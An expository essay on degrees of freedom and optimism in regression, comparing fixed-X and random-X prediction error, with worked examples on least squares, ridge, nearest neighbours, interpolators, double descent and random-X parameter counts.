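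Spuck and Berger (2026), in *A tool to determine the degrees of freedom*, studied regressions in which a tree lets the coefficient of one feature vary with the values of others. With ten features, five splits and 100 observations, such a model had 16 free parameters by their count and about 50 degrees of freedom. They fitted a formula for the degrees of freedom to simulated values like this one and used it in the Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalises degrees of freedom. The criterion selected models more accurately with the formula than with a plain parameter count, and the selected models predicted better.

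All their calibration data were pure noise, partly because Ye had argued that pure noise gives trees the highest degrees of freedom. Tibshirani's last row shows that this is not true of best subset regression. The formula could therefore set the penalty too low when a tree has too few splits to capture several strong effects.

### More regularisation, more degrees of freedom

Regularisation restricts a fit and is meant to lower optimism by more than it raises training error. In ridge regression, raising the penalty λ always lowers the degrees of freedom. *When Does More Regularization Imply Fewer Degrees of Freedom?* (Kaufman and Rosset, 2013) shows that this isn't true of regularisation in general.

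Their simplest example has two responses. The first is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the second is always 2. One procedure chooses the pair of fitted values closest to the responses within a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). A stricter procedure also requires the second fitted value to be zero, which leaves only the disc's horizontal diameter. The first fitted value then equals the first response, and their covariance is 0.33. The looser procedure puts the fit on the edge of the disc in the direction of the data, so the first fitted value is at most half the size of the first response. The covariance falls to 0.16, and the optimism is less than half as large as under the stricter procedure.

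The lasso can behave in the same way. As its penalty falls, a feature can drop out of the model, so the number of nonzero coefficients can decrease. Kaufman and Rosset constructed a case with three features and 1,001 observations in which the degrees of freedom were higher at λ = 0.5 than at λ = 0.1. They estimated the degrees of freedom from the covariances and from the average number of nonzero coefficients, and the results agreed. The training error is also higher at λ = 0.5, so there is no reason to use that value for this problem.

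Ridge regression also has a counterexample, but only when it limits the sum of squared coefficients instead of adding a penalty. For any one data set, some penalty gives the same fit as a given limit, but that penalty changes with the data, so the two forms are different procedures with different degrees of freedom. This counterexample is more contrived than the one for the lasso because it needs noise with unequal variances.

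Kaufman and Rosset prove that if a procedure's permitted fits form a convex set, and Stein's lemma applies, the procedure has no more degrees of freedom than unrestricted least squares on the same features. Without convexity, the degrees of freedom can exceed this limit. For example, suppose a single response has mean 0 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. A procedure that reproduces the response has one degree of freedom, while one that predicts either −1 or 1, whichever is closer to the response, has about eight.

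### Is "effective parameters" a misleading name?

Statisticians often describe degrees of freedom as the effective number of parameters, which Janson and colleagues consider a flawed metaphor. A larger model contains every fit of any smaller model nested within it, so it fits the training data at least as closely. A measure of a model's size, or of how flexibly it follows the data, should therefore never fall when the model grows. But degrees of freedom can fall, and they can also exceed the number of parameters in the largest model.

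They argue that this can happen with ordinary data. In their simulation of best subset regression with 50 observations and 15 features, several subset sizes had more than 15 degrees of freedom. Forward selection, which adds one feature at a time, gave a similar result. But they tried a few sets of features and coefficients before finding one with a pronounced effect, so the simulation doesn't show how common the effect is. Tibshirani's formula is more informative on this point because it shows that the risk arises when there are many strong effects of similar size and the subset is too small to include them all.

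None of this contradicts Efron's theorem, which makes no assumption about how the procedure works. Janson and colleagues accept that degrees of freedom measure optimism. In the two-observation example, 6.64 is exactly the right correction. An analyst who counted one parameter would estimate the prediction error at 45.86 on average, when it is 51.50.

However, 6.64 makes little sense as a parameter count. The number of parameters in a model shouldn't depend on the unknown true means, but the same rule has 1.1 degrees of freedom when those means are 8 and 12. Very high degrees of freedom also don't necessarily make the training error badly misleading. At A = 10,000, the optimism is 5,643, but the prediction error is about 50 million. In the theorem on non-convex sets, the optimism shrinks towards zero with the noise, even as the degrees of freedom grow without limit.

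Researchers still use the classical definition to explain why methods work. A random forest averages many trees, choosing each split from a random subset of the features. Mentch and Zhou found in 2020 that using fewer features per split lowers the forest's degrees of freedom, and they compared the effect to ridge regression. In *Understanding Randomization in Greedy Model Search*, Chen, Klusowski and colleagues (2025) examined this comparison using forward selection, which is easier to analyse than trees. Their randomised version chooses from m random features at each of k steps and averages the fits from many runs. If m = 1 and the p features are orthonormal, the average is the full least squares fit multiplied by k/p, which has only k degrees of freedom even though all p coefficients are nonzero.

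For orthogonal features, Chen and colleagues prove that lowering m never raises the degrees of freedom if each step of ordinary forward selection adds no more degrees of freedom than the previous step. This holds when the true effects are weak. Under further conditions, some value of m also lowers the expected training error, so the fixed-X error falls.

Strong effects can reverse the result. If exactly k features matter and their effects are clear, ordinary forward selection selects the same k features every time, and randomising the search adds degrees of freedom. In simulations with ten relevant features out of 100, randomisation lowered the prediction error at every step when the signal was weak. When the signal was as strong as the noise, randomisation raised the error at step ten and lowered it at every other step.

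Low degrees of freedom alone do not explain good predictions, though. *Why do Random Forests Work?* (2024) reports experiments in which the degrees of freedom of tree ensembles did not always track their prediction error, either at the training inputs or at new ones. This is unsurprising at the training inputs, because prediction error there also depends on how well the ensemble fits the training data.

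### Every interpolator has n degrees of freedom

Jumps can make the degrees of freedom far too high for a parameter count. Interpolators have the opposite problem, because their degrees of freedom are all the same. An interpolator's fitted values are the training responses themselves, so

degrees of freedom = (1/σ²) Σᵢ Cov(yᵢ, yᵢ | X) = (1/σ²) × nσ² = n

The proof uses only the predictor's values at the training inputs. Suppose these inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 10. One interpolator joins neighbouring data points with straight lines. Another does the same but adds 1,000 × sin(πx), which is zero at every whole number. Their predictions differ by 1,000 at x = 2.5, but both have ten degrees of freedom.

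For linear smoothers, Curth and colleagues prove the stronger result that every interpolating smoother has the same hat matrix, the identity. To reproduce every possible set of responses, the smoother must give each response a weight of one in its own fitted value and zero in all the others. Its weights at other inputs can be anything, because they don't affect the hat matrix.

The usual criteria are useless for choosing between interpolators because, as *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) points out, all interpolators have the same training error and the same classical degrees of freedom. For example, Mallows's estimate of the prediction error is 0 + 2σ² for all of them.

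Patil and colleagues illustrate the problem using ridgeless regression, which takes the smallest-norm solution when features outnumber observations. They fit models with 100 observations and between 1 and 300 features. The classical degrees of freedom rose to 100 and stayed there, but the error at new inputs fell again as the number of features grew further, a pattern known as double descent, and the best model was one that fit the training data exactly.

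They add that giving every interpolator the same n degrees of freedom is not a defect if the aim is to measure fixed-X optimism, because that optimism is the same for every interpolator.

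## What changes when predictions are tested at new inputs

Random-X optimism, unlike fixed-X optimism, can differ between two interpolators because it also depends on their predictions away from the training inputs. Rosset and Tibshirani decompose the difference between random-X and fixed-X optimism into a bias part and a variance part.

### Excess bias and excess variance

Fixed-X error is defined for one particular set of training inputs, whereas random-X error averages over all possible sets. To compare them, Rosset and Tibshirani use an intermediate setting called same-X, in which the training inputs are drawn at random and the test cases repeat them with new responses. Same-X error and optimism are therefore the averages of fixed-X error and optimism over possible training inputs. For least squares with d features, fixed-X optimism is 2σ²d/n whatever the inputs are, so same-X optimism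 has the same value.

Let f̄(x) be the average prediction at x over repetitions of the training noise, for a given set of training inputs X. Let x₁ be one of those inputs and x₀ a new one. The usual split into noise, squared bias and variance gives

same-X error = σ² + E[(f̄(x₁) − f(x₁))²] + E[Var(f̂(x₁) | X)]

random-X error = σ² + E[(f̄(x₀) − f(x₀))²] + E[Var(f̂(x₀) | X, x₀)]

The excess bias is the squared-bias term in the second line minus the one in the first. The excess variance is the same difference for the variance terms. Random-X error is therefore same-X error plus the two excesses. Subtracting the expected training error from both sides gives

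random-X optimism = average fixed-X optimism + excess bias + excess variance

This holds for every procedure, and either excess can be negative. The split between bias and variance depends partly on convention. Rosset and Tibshirani count only the training noise as a source of variance. If they also counted the random choice of training inputs, some of the bias would become variance, but the total would stay the same.

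The procedure that ignores the inputs and predicts the average training response everywhere has excess bias when the true mean f(x) varies between inputs. If that variation has variance τ², the squared bias averages τ²(1 − 1/n) at the training inputs and τ²(1 + 1/n) at new inputs. It is smaller at the training inputs because their own true means are part of the average. The excess bias is therefore 2τ²/n. The excess variance is zero because the prediction has variance σ²/n at every input. Adding the excess bias to the fixed-X optimism of 2σ²/n gives a random-X optimism of 2(σ² + τ²)/n. With ten houses, a noise variance of 1 and τ² = 4, the fixed-X optimism is 0.2 and the random-X optimism is 1.0.

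Differences between houses that the procedure leaves out act like extra noise. Bias cancels in Efron's theorem but not at new inputs, so random-X optimism depends directly on the size of the bias.

### Least squares with Gaussian inputs

For least squares with a correct linear model and Gaussian inputs, the random-X optimism has an exact formula. Suppose that each row of the n × d feature table X is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. The responses are y = Xβ + ε, where β is the vector of true coefficients and the noise has variance σ². The least squares estimate is

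β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy = β + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε

The residuals are (I − H)ε, where H is the hat matrix. Since I − H is a projection with trace n − d, their expected sum of squares is σ²(n − d), which gives

expected training error = σ²(1 − d/n)

At a new input x₀ with response y₀, the miss has two independent parts:

y₀ − x₀ᵀβ̂ = ε₀ − x₀ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε

The new noise ε₀ contributes σ². The second part has mean zero, so there is no bias, and its variance for given inputs is σ²x₀ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x₀. Averaging over x₀ gives σ² trace(Σ(XᵀX)⁻¹), because E[x₀x₀ᵀ] = Σ.

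The last step is to average over the training inputs. For Gaussian inputs the matrix XᵀX has what statisticians call a Wishart distribution, and the mean of its inverse is Σ⁻¹/(n − d − 1), provided that d is less than n − 1. The two covariance matrices cancel. What remains is the trace of the d × d identity matrix divided by n − d − 1, so

random-X error = σ²(1 + d/(n − d − 1))

random-X optimism = σ²(d/n + d/(n − d − 1))

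With a single normal feature of mean 0 and variance 1, XᵀX is the sum of n squared normal variables. The sum averages n, but its reciprocal averages 1/(n − 2). This is more than 1/n because the occasional small sum has a very large reciprocal. With ten observations, the average reciprocal is 1/8.

Compared with the fixed-X optimism of 2σ²d/n, the contribution of the training error is the same, but that of the prediction error rises from σ²d/n to σ²d/(n − d − 1). Here are the values for 100 observations, in units of σ²:

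| Features | Training error | Fixed-X error | Random-X error | Fixed-X optimism | Random-X optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.02 | 1.00 | 1.52 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 1.90 | 11.0 | 1.80 | 10.9 |
| 98 | 0.02 | 1.98 | 99.0 | 1.96 | 99.0 |

With ten features, fixed-X and random-X optimism are almost equal. With 98 features, random-X optimism is about fifty times fixed-X optimism, and with 99, the expected random-X error is infinite.

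The difference between the last two columns is the excess variance,

σ² × (d/n) × (d + 1)/(n − d − 1)

Rosset and Tibshirani point out that this formula is still correct when f is not linear, because the variance of a least squares prediction doesn't depend on f. But the excess bias is then no longer zero, so the optimism is higher than in the table.

### Why nearly collinear inputs are so costly

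The term x₀ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x₀ is responsible for the huge errors in the bottom rows. It is easiest to understand one direction at a time. Let v₁, …, v_d be the perpendicular directions in feature space that belong to the eigenvalues e₁, …, e_d of XᵀX. The variance of the prediction at any input x is

σ² Σⱼ (x·vⱼ)²/eⱼ

where x·vⱼ is how far x extends in direction j. A small eⱼ means that the training inputs hardly vary in that direction, so the data barely determine the slope there and the noise can tilt it a long way.

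This does not inflate the average variance at the training inputs. The squares (xᵢ·vⱼ)² add up to eⱼ, so every direction contributes σ²/n to that average, however small its eigenvalue. The slope along a direction with a small eigenvalue may be badly wrong, but no training input is far enough along that direction for the error to change its prediction much.

A new input can lie much farther out in some direction than the training inputs do. Suppose the inputs have variance 1 in some direction in the population, but their mean square in that direction is only 0.01 in a sample of 100. Then eⱼ is 1, and this direction alone contributes σ² to the variance of the prediction at a typical new input, compared with 0.01σ² at the training inputs.

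Collinearity in the population therefore does not harm prediction. If floor area and number of rooms rise together across the housing market, they will do so in new houses too, and predictions will seldom depend much on the poorly estimated combination of coefficients. This is why Σ cancels in the derivation. Prediction suffers when the sample is more collinear than the population.

As the number of features d approaches the number of observations n, it becomes almost unavoidable that the training inputs vary little in some direction. *Double Descent Demystified* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) explains this geometrically. The first observation varies in one direction, and each later one mostly overlaps with directions that earlier ones already cover. When there are as many observations as features, the inputs vary substantially in every direction only if the last observation extends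 far in the single direction the others missed, which is unlikely. In large samples of independent features with variance 1, the smallest mean square in any direction is about (1 − √(d/n))². This is 0.47 when d/n is 0.1, 0.086 when it is 0.5, and 0.0026 when it is 0.9.

According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the explosion requires three conditions. The training inputs must vary slightly in some direction, new inputs must vary much more in that direction, and the responses must contain something that the best linear model cannot fit, such as noise. Ridge regression prevents the explosion by keeping the eigenvalues above a minimum. Schaeffer and colleagues also fitted least squares to three real data sets, on life expectancy, Californian house prices and diabetes, and varied the number of observations. In all three, the test error peaked sharply when the number of observations equalled the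 number of features.

### Inputs that are not Gaussian

Gaussian inputs might look like a special case that makes the formula of little practical use. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, shows that they are close to the best case. His argument uses leverage, the weight of a response in its own fitted value. Add the new input to the training set as observation n + 1, and let ℓ be its leverage there. The average variance at a new input is then

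σ² E[ℓ/(1 − ℓ)]

The n + 1 leverages add up to d, so ℓ averages d/(n + 1). The function ℓ/(1 − ℓ) is convex, so its average is at least its value at the average leverage. This gives a lower bound of σ²d/(n − d + 1) for every input distribution. For Gaussian inputs, the value is σ²d/(n − d − 1). With 100 observations and 50 features, the bound is 0.98σ² and the Gaussian value is 1.02σ².

Excess variance can be much higher than with Gaussian inputs if the leverages are uneven, so that a few observations determine most of the fit. Rosset and Tibshirani simulated 100 observations with 50 features, in five blocks with strong correlations. The Gaussian formula predicted the excess variance very accurately when the features were normal or uniform. When they had a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with four degrees of freedom), the excess variance was considerably higher than the formula gave.

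For large samples, Patil and colleagues show a limit theorem that doesn't require normality. If d/n approaches a constant ξ below 1, the random-X optimism approaches σ²(ξ + ξ/(1 − ξ)). The theorem does require each input to be a linear mixture of independent components whose tails are not too heavy. Rosset and Tibshirani warn that this is a real restriction because the mixing averages out long tails. The theorem therefore covers inputs with long tails or with complicated dependence, but not with both.

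Suppose that one house in fifty has a swimming pool. A random sample of 100 houses has a 13% chance of including none, and then the data contain no information about what a pool is worth. Mourtada proves that in such cases every procedure has an infinite worst-case error over all possible coefficients. He also proves that when the inputs are not degenerate in this way, no procedure has a lower worst-case error than least squares. Avoiding the errors in the table therefore requires some further knowledge about the coefficients, for example that they are small.

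### The signs of the two excesses

Rosset and Tibshirani prove that for least squares neither excess is ever negative, so random-X error is never below same-X error. They assume that the noise is independent of the inputs and that no feature is a linear combination of the others. They don't assume that f is linear or that the inputs are normal.

The proof for the variance extends the point about reciprocals to matrices. The average of (XᵀX)⁻¹ is at least as large as the inverse of the average of XᵀX. Replacing the first with the second gives the fixed-X variance, σ²d/n, so the random-X variance is at least that large.

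The proof for the bias compares two samples. The average prediction f̄ is the least squares fit to the true means at the n training inputs. Suppose we draw n new inputs from the same distribution and fit their true means in the same way. At the new inputs, this second fit has a squared error from the true means no larger than that of f̄, because it minimises that error there. Since the two samples have the same distribution, the second fit's error at the new inputs equals, on average, the error of f̄ at the training inputs. The average squared error of f̄ is therefore at least as large at new inputs as at training inputs.

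The bias argument also works for linear smoothers that minimise squared error plus a penalty, because the two penalties are equal on average and cancel. These smoothers include smoothing splines, which penalise curvature, and ridge regression.

Excess bias can be larger than the bias at the training inputs. This happened in Rosset and Tibshirani's simulations with 50 features when the true function was proportional to the sum of the features' absolute values, which a linear model cannot represent. If the nonlinear part of the true function acted exactly like extra noise, as it does in the example with the constant prediction, the excess bias would be about three times as large as the bias at the training inputs. Correcting the training error for variance alone therefore gives a far too optimistic estimate of prediction error when the model is wrong.

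### Ridge regression can have a lower variance at new inputs

The variance result does not extend to ridge regression. As the penalty λ grows, the variance falls towards zero at both the training inputs and new ones, but Rosset and Tibshirani prove that for large enough λ it is lower at the new inputs. This result, which surprised them, means that random-X error can be lower than same-X error.

One simulation used 300 observations of 100 independent standard normal features, with responses that were pure noise. With no penalty, the least squares formulas give predictions whose variance is 1.51 times as large at new inputs as at training inputs. In the simulation, this ratio fell below 1 when the penalty λ was about 250 and approached 0.748 as λ increased further.

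The influence of each response on its own fitted value explains this. When λ is very large, the ridge prediction at x is approximately

(1/λ) Σᵢ (xᵢ·x) yᵢ

so each response has a weight proportional to the dot product of its input with x. For two different inputs with 100 features, the squared dot product averages 100. For an input with itself it averages 10,200. At a training input, the squared weights therefore add up to 299 × 100 + 10,200 = 40,100 on average, in units of 1/λ². At a new input there is no such match, and they add up to 300 × 100 = 30,000. The ratio of the two sums is 0.748.

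Least squares predictions are worse at new inputs because a new input can lie in a direction that the training inputs hardly cover. Heavy regularisation removes this problem, but the noise at each training input still affects the prediction there more than the noise at any other training input does, which can make the variance higher at training inputs than at new ones. The difference is small in practice. At λ = 1,000 the variance at the training inputs is at most 0.04σ², so moving to new inputs cannot reduce the error by more than that. Ridge regression also has a nonnegative excess bias, which can outweigh the reduction when the features affect the response.

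### Nearest neighbours and the bias-variance tradeoff

For k-nearest neighbours the excess variance is exactly zero. Every prediction is an average of k responses, so its variance is σ²/k at any input, old or new. Only the bias changes. A training input is one of its own k neighbours, and that neighbour contributes no bias. The other k − 1 are its nearest neighbours among the remaining n − 1 inputs. If B(n, k) is the average squared bias at new inputs with n observations and k neighbours, then

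excess bias = B(n, k) − (1 − 1/k)² B(n − 1, k − 1)

Rosset and Tibshirani expect this to be positive for moderate k and large n, but they do not have a proof.

Textbooks usually teach that a more complex model has lower bias and higher variance. Curth argues that this intuition comes from fixed-X settings, where one-nearest-neighbour has no bias. At a new input, the single closest neighbour may predict the outcome poorly.

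She splits the bias at a new input into two parts. The matching bias arises because the average position of the neighbours differs from the new input. The averaging bias arises because f is curved, so the average of its values at the neighbours differs from its value at their average position. Suppose there are training inputs at 0 and 1 and a new input at 0.4. If f(x) = x, using one neighbour gives a prediction of 0, which is 0.4 too low, and using two gives 0.5, which is 0.1 too high. If f(x) = x², the true mean is 0.16. Using one neighbour again gives 0, but using two gives 0.5, which is 0.34 too high. Of this, 0.09 is matching bias and 0.25 is averaging bias.

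To see how the two balance, Curth simulated 100 observations with five uniformly distributed features and a nonlinear true function. At the training inputs, the bias rose steadily with k, as the textbooks describe. At new inputs, the bias was U-shaped. Bias and variance both fell as k went from 1 to 10, which is a drop from 100 classical degrees of freedom to ten, so there was no tradeoff between them in that range. When she removed the noise from the responses, an intermediate k was still best at new inputs. Matching bias was by far the larger part of the total.

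This example involves no neural network and no surplus of parameters, so it supports her claim that the change of test inputs alone can break the textbook rule. The size of the effect depends on how far apart the inputs are. With five features, 100 points are far apart, but with one feature they would be close together and the bias from using a single neighbour would be small.

### Double descent

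Curth applies the same reasoning to double descent. Fixed-X error cannot fall again once the model interpolates, because it is 2σ² for every interpolator. She fitted linear regressions to 100 observations with a noise variance of 0.25, in which only the first 50 features affected the response. The fixed-X error followed a U shape up to 100 features and then stayed constant. Only the error at new inputs showed double descent.

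Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) make the same comparison for a correct linear model in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*. The error exceeds σ² by at most σ² at the training inputs, but at new inputs the excess grows without limit as the number of features approaches the number of observations from either side. They conclude that fixed-X error, which much of classical regression theory relies on, is not always a good proxy for random-X error.

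In Curth's view, statisticians were slow to notice double descent partly because they had focused on fixed inputs. This can only be part of the explanation, because Stein and Tukey worked on random-X error for least squares in the 1960s, and a formula that grows very large near d = n was known long before anyone spoke of double descent. Earlier work did not cover the other side of the peak, where d exceeds n. To see the second descent, a statistician had to keep adding features after the fit was already perfect, and there seemed to be little reason to do that.

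### An interpolator that predicts as well as possible

The two errors differ most clearly for an interpolator whose predictions at new inputs become perfect as the data accumulate. Some Nadaraya–Watson predictors are simple examples. A Nadaraya–Watson predictor is a weighted average of the training responses, with weights that decrease with distance according to a function called the kernel. If the kernel becomes infinite at distance zero, each response alone determines the average at its own input, so the predictor reproduces the training data.

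In 1998 Devroye and colleagues proved that the predictions of one such method converge to the true function. *Does data interpolation contradict statistical optimality?* (2018) showed that with a related kernel, the error can also fall as fast as the best possible method's under standard smoothness assumptions. This kernel raises the distance to a small negative power and ignores observations outside a window.

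For example, suppose the training inputs are evenly spaced on a line, and each prediction is an average of the responses within ten spacings, weighted by distance to the power −0.4. Midway between two training inputs, 20 responses share the weight fairly evenly, and the prediction has a variance of 0.059σ², compared with 0.05σ² for a plain average of 20 responses. At a training input the variance is σ², because that input's response gets all the weight, but one hundredth of a spacing away it gets only about 36%. *Deep learning* (2021) describes the result as a smooth estimate with small spikes at the data points.

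With more data, the window can become narrower and still contain more observations, so both bias and variance at new inputs go to zero. The limiting values are:

| | At the training inputs | At new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Squared bias | 0 | 0 |
| Variance | σ² | 0 |
| Prediction error | 2σ² | σ² |
| Optimism | 2σ² | σ² |

As the amount of data grows, the error at new inputs approaches σ², the lowest possible error. Patil and colleagues point out that the fixed-X error stays σ² above that minimum however much data there is. The excess variance in the decomposition therefore approaches −σ². Even with the lowest possible error at new inputs, the optimism there is still σ², because the training error is zero.

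Curth objects to the common name for this phenomenon, "benign overfitting". If overfitting means a large gap between prediction error and training error, it is harmful by definition, so she prefers the term "benign interpolation". In a fixed-X setting, interpolation can be benign only if the responses have no noise.

Most interpolators fall short of this ideal. One-nearest-neighbour has a variance of σ² everywhere, so its random-X error only falls to 2σ² even with unlimited data. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) uses the term "tempered overfitting" for cases like this, where the limiting error is higher than the best possible but lower than that of a random guess.

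The spikes also matter when a later step of an analysis uses the model's predictions at the training inputs. In causal inference, for example, researchers sometimes use machine learning to estimate intermediate quantities, such as a patient's expected outcome without treatment, and then use the estimates for the same patients in a further calculation. An interpolator would return each patient's recorded outcome, including the noise, so Curth recommends that researchers continue to fit the model on one part of the sample and apply it to another.

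### When the two errors agree

Patil and colleagues say that fixed-X and random-X error can generally be expected to behave similarly for smooth functions with few features and many observations. The squared difference between f̂ and f, averaged over n random inputs, is usually close to its average over the whole population. This may not hold at the training inputs, because f̂ depends on them. It does hold if f̂ − f belongs to a class of functions simple enough that the two averages are close for every function in it at once. A predictor with a spike at each training input does not belong to such a class.

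Rosset and Tibshirani also estimate the size of the gap. Under suitable conditions, it is at most of the same order as the amount by which the prediction error exceeds σ². If a method converges to the true function, the gap therefore becomes negligible compared with the prediction error.

The difference between random-X and same-X error shrinks with more observations, but it need not become negligible compared with the optimism, which also shrinks. For a correct linear model with ten Gaussian features, the excess variance falls from 6% of the fixed-X optimism with 100 observations to 0.6% with 1,000. For the constant prediction with 1,000 houses, a noise variance of 1 and a variance of 4 between the true means, the same-X error is 4.997 and the random-X error is 5.005, a difference of less than 0.2%. But the random-X optimism is 0.010, five times the fixed-X optimism of 0.002, and this ratio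 stays the same however many houses the agent adds.

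## Counting parameters by matching a predictor to least squares

By Efron's theorem, dividing fixed-X optimism by 2σ²/n gives the degrees of freedom. The same division gives strange results for random-X optimism. A least squares fit with 90 Gaussian features and 100 observations has a random-X optimism of 10.9σ², which would translate to 545 parameters rather than 90. Patil and colleagues instead find the number of features that a least squares regression would need to have the same optimism as the predictor.

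### A metric and a reference family

Similarly, an engine has ten horsepower if it does work as fast as ten standard horses, whatever happens inside it.

The recipe has two ingredients. One is a metric, a number that is higher for more complex predictors. The other is a reference family, a series of models indexed by their number of parameters d. The complexity of a predictor is then the smallest d for which

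metric of the predictor ≤ metric of the reference model with d parameters

Patil and colleagues liken the reference family to the units of a measurement. A different metric or family would give a different measure of complexity. An analyst needs to know only the predictor's value of the metric, so the recipe applies to a tree ensemble or a commercial program as well as to a regression.

### The classical count as a special case

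Suppose the metric is fixed-X optimism and the reference family is least squares. Least squares with d linearly independent features has a fixed-X optimism of 2σ²d/n, regardless of which features are used. By Efron's theorem, any other predictor's fixed-X optimism is 2σ²/n times its classical degrees of freedom. The two match when d equals that predictor's classical degrees of freedom, so the recipe gives exactly the classical degrees of freedom.

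With n observations, at most n features can be linearly independent, so the fixed-X optimism of least squares never exceeds 2σ². Other procedures can exceed this limit. With two observations and unit noise, the limit is 2, but the rule that keeps the larger of two responses had an optimism of 6.64. To match such procedures to least squares, Patil and colleagues extend the line 2σ²d/n beyond d = n. The rule's 6.64 degrees of freedom are therefore an extrapolation and don't correspond to any actual least squares regression on two observations.

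### Matching random-X optimism

Patil and colleagues' new measure keeps least squares as the reference but changes the metric to random-X optimism. Random-X optimism depends on the distribution of the inputs and responses, so they have to specify one for the reference data. They choose n observations of d Gaussian features, with a true mean linear in those features and noise of variance σ². The random-X optimism of least squares is then σ²(d/n + d/(n − d − 1)), as derived earlier.

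Let x be the predictor's normalised optimism, meaning its random-X optimism divided by σ². (Here x is not an input.) The random-X degrees of freedom are the number d between 0 and n − 1 that solves

x = d/n + d/(n − d − 1)

The degrees of freedom d need not be a whole number. With 100 observations, least squares has a normalised optimism of 0.479 with 21 features and 0.506 with 22. A predictor with a normalised optimism of x = 0.5 therefore has 21.8 degrees of freedom.

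Patil and colleagues apply the definition in two ways. The emergent version uses the predictor's optimism on the real responses, and the intrinsic version uses its optimism after training on pure noise.

To solve the equation, multiply both sides by n(n − d − 1) and collect the terms:

d² − (2n − 1 + nx)d + n(n − 1)x = 0

At d = 0 the left-hand side is n(n − 1)x, which is zero or positive. At d = n − 1 it is −n(n − 1), which is negative. One root therefore lies between 0 and n − 1, and the other lies above n − 1, where the formula no longer describes least squares. The smaller root is

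d = ½ [2n − 1 + nx − √((2n − 1 + nx)² − 4n(n − 1)x)]

For the regression with 90 features, x is 10.9. The term before the square root is 1,289 and the square root is 1,109, so d = (1,289 − 1,109)/2 = 90.

When n is large, the 1 in n − d − 1 hardly matters. Without it, the share z = d/n satisfies x = z + z/(1 − z), or z² − (x + 2)z + x = 0. The solution is

ω(x) = 1 + x/2 − √(1 + x²/4)

so the degrees of freedom are approximately nω(x). This approximation is always slightly too high, but by less than one. When x is small, the square root is close to 1 and ω(x) is close to x/2. The degrees of freedom are then about nx/2, which is the classical conversion.

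The values for 100 observations are:

| Normalised optimism x | Exact d | Large-n approximation | Classical conversion nx/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 21.8 | 21.9 | 25 |
| 1 | 37.9 | 38.2 | 50 |
| 2 | 58.1 | 58.6 | 100 |
| 10 | 89.2 | 90.1 | 500 |
| 100 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 5,000 |

### The ceiling at n − 1

The exact values in the table all stay below n − 1 = 99 because the random-X optimism of least squares grows without limit as the number of features d approaches n − 1. Any predictor with finite optimism, however badly it overfits, therefore has the same optimism as some least-squares regression with fewer than n − 1 features, and only infinite optimism corresponds to n − 1 itself.

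The classical count has no ceiling because the extended straight line for fixed-X optimism has no end.

Near its ceiling, the random-X count changes little as the optimism grows. Each doubling of the optimism roughly halves the remaining distance to the ceiling, so with 100 observations a rise in x from 10 to 100 adds only nine degrees of freedom. Two predictors with 98.0 and 98.5 degrees of freedom can therefore have very different prediction errors, and the optimism itself is more informative in this range.

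The reference family stops at n − 1 features, although ridgeless regression can use more. Beyond n features, the optimism of ridgeless regression can fall again, so some optimism values would match two regressions, one on each side of the peak. With this limit, every predictor with more parameters than observations matches a single regression with fewer features than observations.

### An earlier count without a ceiling

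Testing at new inputs does not by itself produce a ceiling. *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression*, by Luan, Lee and Zhu, proposed a count for linear smoothers three years earlier that also uses new inputs. Let H be the hat matrix and h₀ the list of weights that the smoother gives to the training responses when it predicts at a new input. The predictive model degrees of freedom are

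trace(H) + (n/2) [E‖h₀‖² − trace(HᵀH)/n]

where ‖h₀‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The first term is the classical count. The bracket is the excess variance in units of σ², so the second term corrects the count for the change of test inputs. If the new inputs were drawn at random from the training inputs, the bracket would be zero and only the classical count would remain.

Patil and colleagues point out that the average of this count over training inputs is n/(2σ²) times the optimism on pure noise. Luan, Lee and Zhu therefore use random inputs but keep the classical conversion nx/2. For least squares with d Gaussian features, the expected count is

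(d/2)(1 + n/(n − d − 1))

With 100 observations, this gives 10.6 degrees of freedom for 10 features, 76 for 50, 545 for 90 and 4,949 for 98. Matching to least squares gives 10, 50, 90 and 98, the number of features in each case. Both calculations use the same optimism, so the ceiling comes entirely from the matching.

On the linear scale, the amount one more feature adds to the expected count depends on how many features there are already. The eleventh adds 1.1, and the ninety-first adds 69. Past n features the count usually falls. Luan, Lee and Zhu generated 10,000 random correlation matrices for up to 100 features, with 20 observations each, and added the features one at a time. Beyond the twentieth feature, the count did not rise in 98.4% of the steps.

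Curth and colleagues also count effective parameters at unseen inputs, as n times the average sum of squared weights. For the regression with 90 features, this count averages 1,000. When they plotted test error against their measure for trees, boosting and regression on random features, the double descent shape disappeared.

The linear scale is more practical because an analyst can multiply the predictive model degrees of freedom by 2σ²/n and add the result to the training error, as in Mallows's Cp. This corrects for variance at new inputs, but any excess bias needs a separate estimate. An analyst who starts from the matched count has to convert it back into optimism before making the same correction.

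For linear smoothers with the same number of observations, the expected predictive count and the intrinsic matched count give the same ranking, because each is an increasing function of the optimism on pure noise. They differ only in scale. The matched count is easier to interpret as a number of parameters, since a correctly specified regression with 90 Gaussian features has a matched count of 90.

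### Interpolators on the two scales

Unlike the classical count, both random-X counts can tell interpolators apart. An interpolating smoother has the identity as its hat matrix, so the predictive model degrees of freedom simplify to

n/2 + (n/2) E‖h₀‖²

and depend only on how the smoother spreads its weights at new inputs. A prediction that copies one response has a sum of squared weights of 1. One that averages two responses equally has a sum of ½.

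Luan, Lee and Zhu worked out several examples with a single input on a finite interval. In each example, the method predicts a weighted average of the two neighbouring training responses. If all the weight goes to the nearer neighbour, the method is one-nearest-neighbour and has n predictive model degrees of freedom.

Joining the data points with straight lines spreads the weight more evenly. If the new input is a fraction z of the way from one training input to the next, the weights are 1 − z and z. The average of (1 − z)² + z² is 2/3, so the count is n/2 + n/3, or 0.833n. Two curved weighting schemes gave 0.867n and 0.863n.

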